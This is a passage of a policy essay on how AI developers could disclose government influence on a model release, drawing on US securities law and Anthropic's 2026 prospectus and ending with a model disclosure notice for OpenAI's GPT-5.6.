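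Investors have stronger rights than customers to an accurate account. Under the Securities Act of 1933, buyers can sue if the registration statement a company files before selling shares to the public contains a materially false statement or omits a fact needed to keep it from being misleading. They need not prove intent to deceive. Later statements fall under the Securities and Exchange Commission's (SEC) Rule 10b-5, which could cover a blog post about a release, but investors then have to prove intent or recklessness. The Supreme Court held in *Macquarie Infrastructure v. Moab Partners* (2024) that silence alone does not violate the rule, though a half-truth can.

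An event can be material before it happens. In *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), the Supreme Court weighed the probability of an uncertain event against its size. To use invented figures, if a developer sees a 5% chance of an order that would cost it $4 billion, the expected loss is $200 million, more than the $130 million assumed earlier for the GPT-5.6 delay. A company could therefore mislead investors by discussing its launch plans without mentioning such an order, even if it thought the order unlikely.

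Anthropic had to apply these rules in the prospectus for its 2026 share sale. Business Standard's *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) reports that the company described the June restrictions and shutdown and warned that similar actions could happen again. Anthropic was wise to present the June order as a past event, because courts have let investors sue companies that described a risk as hypothetical after it had already occurred.

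Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* that the prospectus also lists the White House's framework for testing models before release and the possible return of export controls among the company's risks. A business deciding whether to rely on Fable would want to know that the controls could return, but few customers will look for this in a prospectus. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, counted about 94 pages of risks in a filing of roughly 300.

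### Seven elements of a good account

The account should name the **source** of the input. "The US government" is too vague, because the Commerce Department can issue a binding order and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy can't. Naming an office rarely exposes a secret, and a developer can avoid embarrassing officials by leaving out their names. If an intelligence agency's interest in the model is sensitive, the developer can refer to "a US national security agency".

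Customers also need to know the **legal force** of the government's input, and which law any order was based on. If an official mentioned consequences for refusing, the developer can quote the official's words without calling them a threat, which gives the official less to dispute.

Stating what legal force the government's involvement had can also keep readers from inferring that the state approved the release. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) has the standard notice that no regulatory body has "approved or disapproved of these securities" and that claiming otherwise is a crime. A developer could similarly write that its release needed no government permission and that official testing was not an endorsement. If the release did need permission, as Fable's return did, the developer should say so.

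The account should give the government's stated reason separately from the developer's own view, so that readers don't assume both found the same danger. A broad description, such as "officials were concerned about hacking", gives attackers nothing to use. If officials gave no reason or classified it, the developer can say so.

A developer should describe the **effect on the release** by comparing the planned date, users, safeguards and model with the actual ones. A planned date is of little use to competitors once it has passed, and customers will notice new refusals whether or not the developer explains them, which weakens any objection that launch plans are trade secrets. The account should also cover effects on testing. For example, the White House's request that US agencies test before UK AISI may not change a launch date, but it could explain why a system card has no British results.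 A specific list of changes is also less likely to sound like official approval than a phrase such as "government-reviewed".

The developer should then say how dangerous it judged the model to be before the government's input, whether that input changed its judgement, and whether it agrees with the outcome. This makes clear that the developer remains responsible for the release and is not relying on official approval.

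The Pentagon's use of Anthropic's press statements against the company suggests that this element carries the greatest risk of retaliation. Stanciuc reports that Anthropic warns in its prospectus that its public positions could bring "heightened scrutiny, political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". Curi wrote that the FTC's focus on Anthropic appeared to confirm that warning, but the agency also subpoenaed OpenAI and said people at other AI companies had received demands to testify.

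A developer can reduce the risk, but not remove it, by writing down its rating before officials respond, using the same short format for every release, and stating any disagreement in one sentence without guessing at motives. A law requiring all large developers to publish such accounts would help more, because officials would find it harder to single out one company for publishing its own.

SB 53 offers a good model for explaining **what the developer has withheld and why**. The developer should say what kind of information is missing, why it is missing, and whether it was withheld by the developer's own choice, at an official's request or because the law required it. Officials may dislike being named as the source of the secrecy, but being named gives them a reason to ask for it only when they need it. Sometimes the description would itself reveal too much. For example, if a notice mentions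 a missing biology result, attackers could infer that the model is worth trying. The developer could then use a broader description or delay the notice.

Finally, the account should give a **date for an update**. The SEC's 2023 rule on disclosing cyberattacks is one model. A listed company must report an attack within four business days of deciding that it is material. If the attorney general finds that publication would pose a substantial risk to national security or public safety, the company can wait up to 30 days. The attorney general can extend this by another 30 days, and by 60 more in extraordinary circumstances. Officials therefore have to keep justifying the secrecy. A developer could similarly commit to publishing withheld information after 30 days unless officials gave a new reason to wait.

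Developers can also use updates to correct early omissions. Anthropic's second statement, summarised by MLex (2026), named Amazon, which the first had omitted. Officials are less likely to see an update as a new attack on them if the developer announces its date in advance.

### A model disclosure for GPT-5.6

The following notice applies the seven elements to OpenAI's release. "Reported" marks facts from press accounts, and "unknown" marks facts that are not public. OpenAI supplied most of the rest in its June 26 post. The company could have put the same text in both its announcement and its system card, so readers of either would get the full explanation.

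> **Government influence on the release of GPT-5.6 (June 26, 2026).** The US government asked OpenAI to limit this release. The request reportedly came from the National Cyber Director's office and the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, but its date and wording are unknown. OpenAI describes its cooperation as voluntary. It is unknown whether any official mentioned consequences for refusing. Officials reportedly had security concerns about the model's hacking ability, but it is unknown whether they gave OpenAI any evidence it did not already have. Only a small group of partners can use GPT-5.6 for now. There are reportedly about 20, each approved by the government. It is unknown whether officials have rejected any partner, or when OpenAI had planned to release the model generally. OpenAI rates the model below its Critical threshold for hacking. It had its own reasons for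 a phased release, because tests cannot capture every kind of misuse, but it is unknown how limited the launch would have been without the request. OpenAI opposes this government process as a long-term default, but considers cooperation the best way to reach more users soon. The partners' names and the results of any US government tests are withheld, and it is unknown whether officials asked OpenAI to withhold them. The next update will come on July 10, or on the day of general release if that is earlier. **Update (July 9, 2026).** GPT-5.6 is now generally available. The White House says that OpenAI needed no permission and that government testing is not an endorsement. OpenAI made many changes during its talks with officials, but it is unknown what they were or which of them officials had requested. UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking in every round of its tests. OpenAI worked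 to fix them, but UK AISI expects to find more. CAISI reportedly tested the model too, but its results are unknown, as is when OpenAI will publish them.

OpenAI could probably explain most of the unknowns in a sentence each, without helping an attacker. It knows when it had planned to launch, whether officials rejected a customer and which changes they requested. It might need officials' agreement to publish CAISI's results or any classified evidence, but it could at least say that such material existed and when officials would next review whether to keep it secret.
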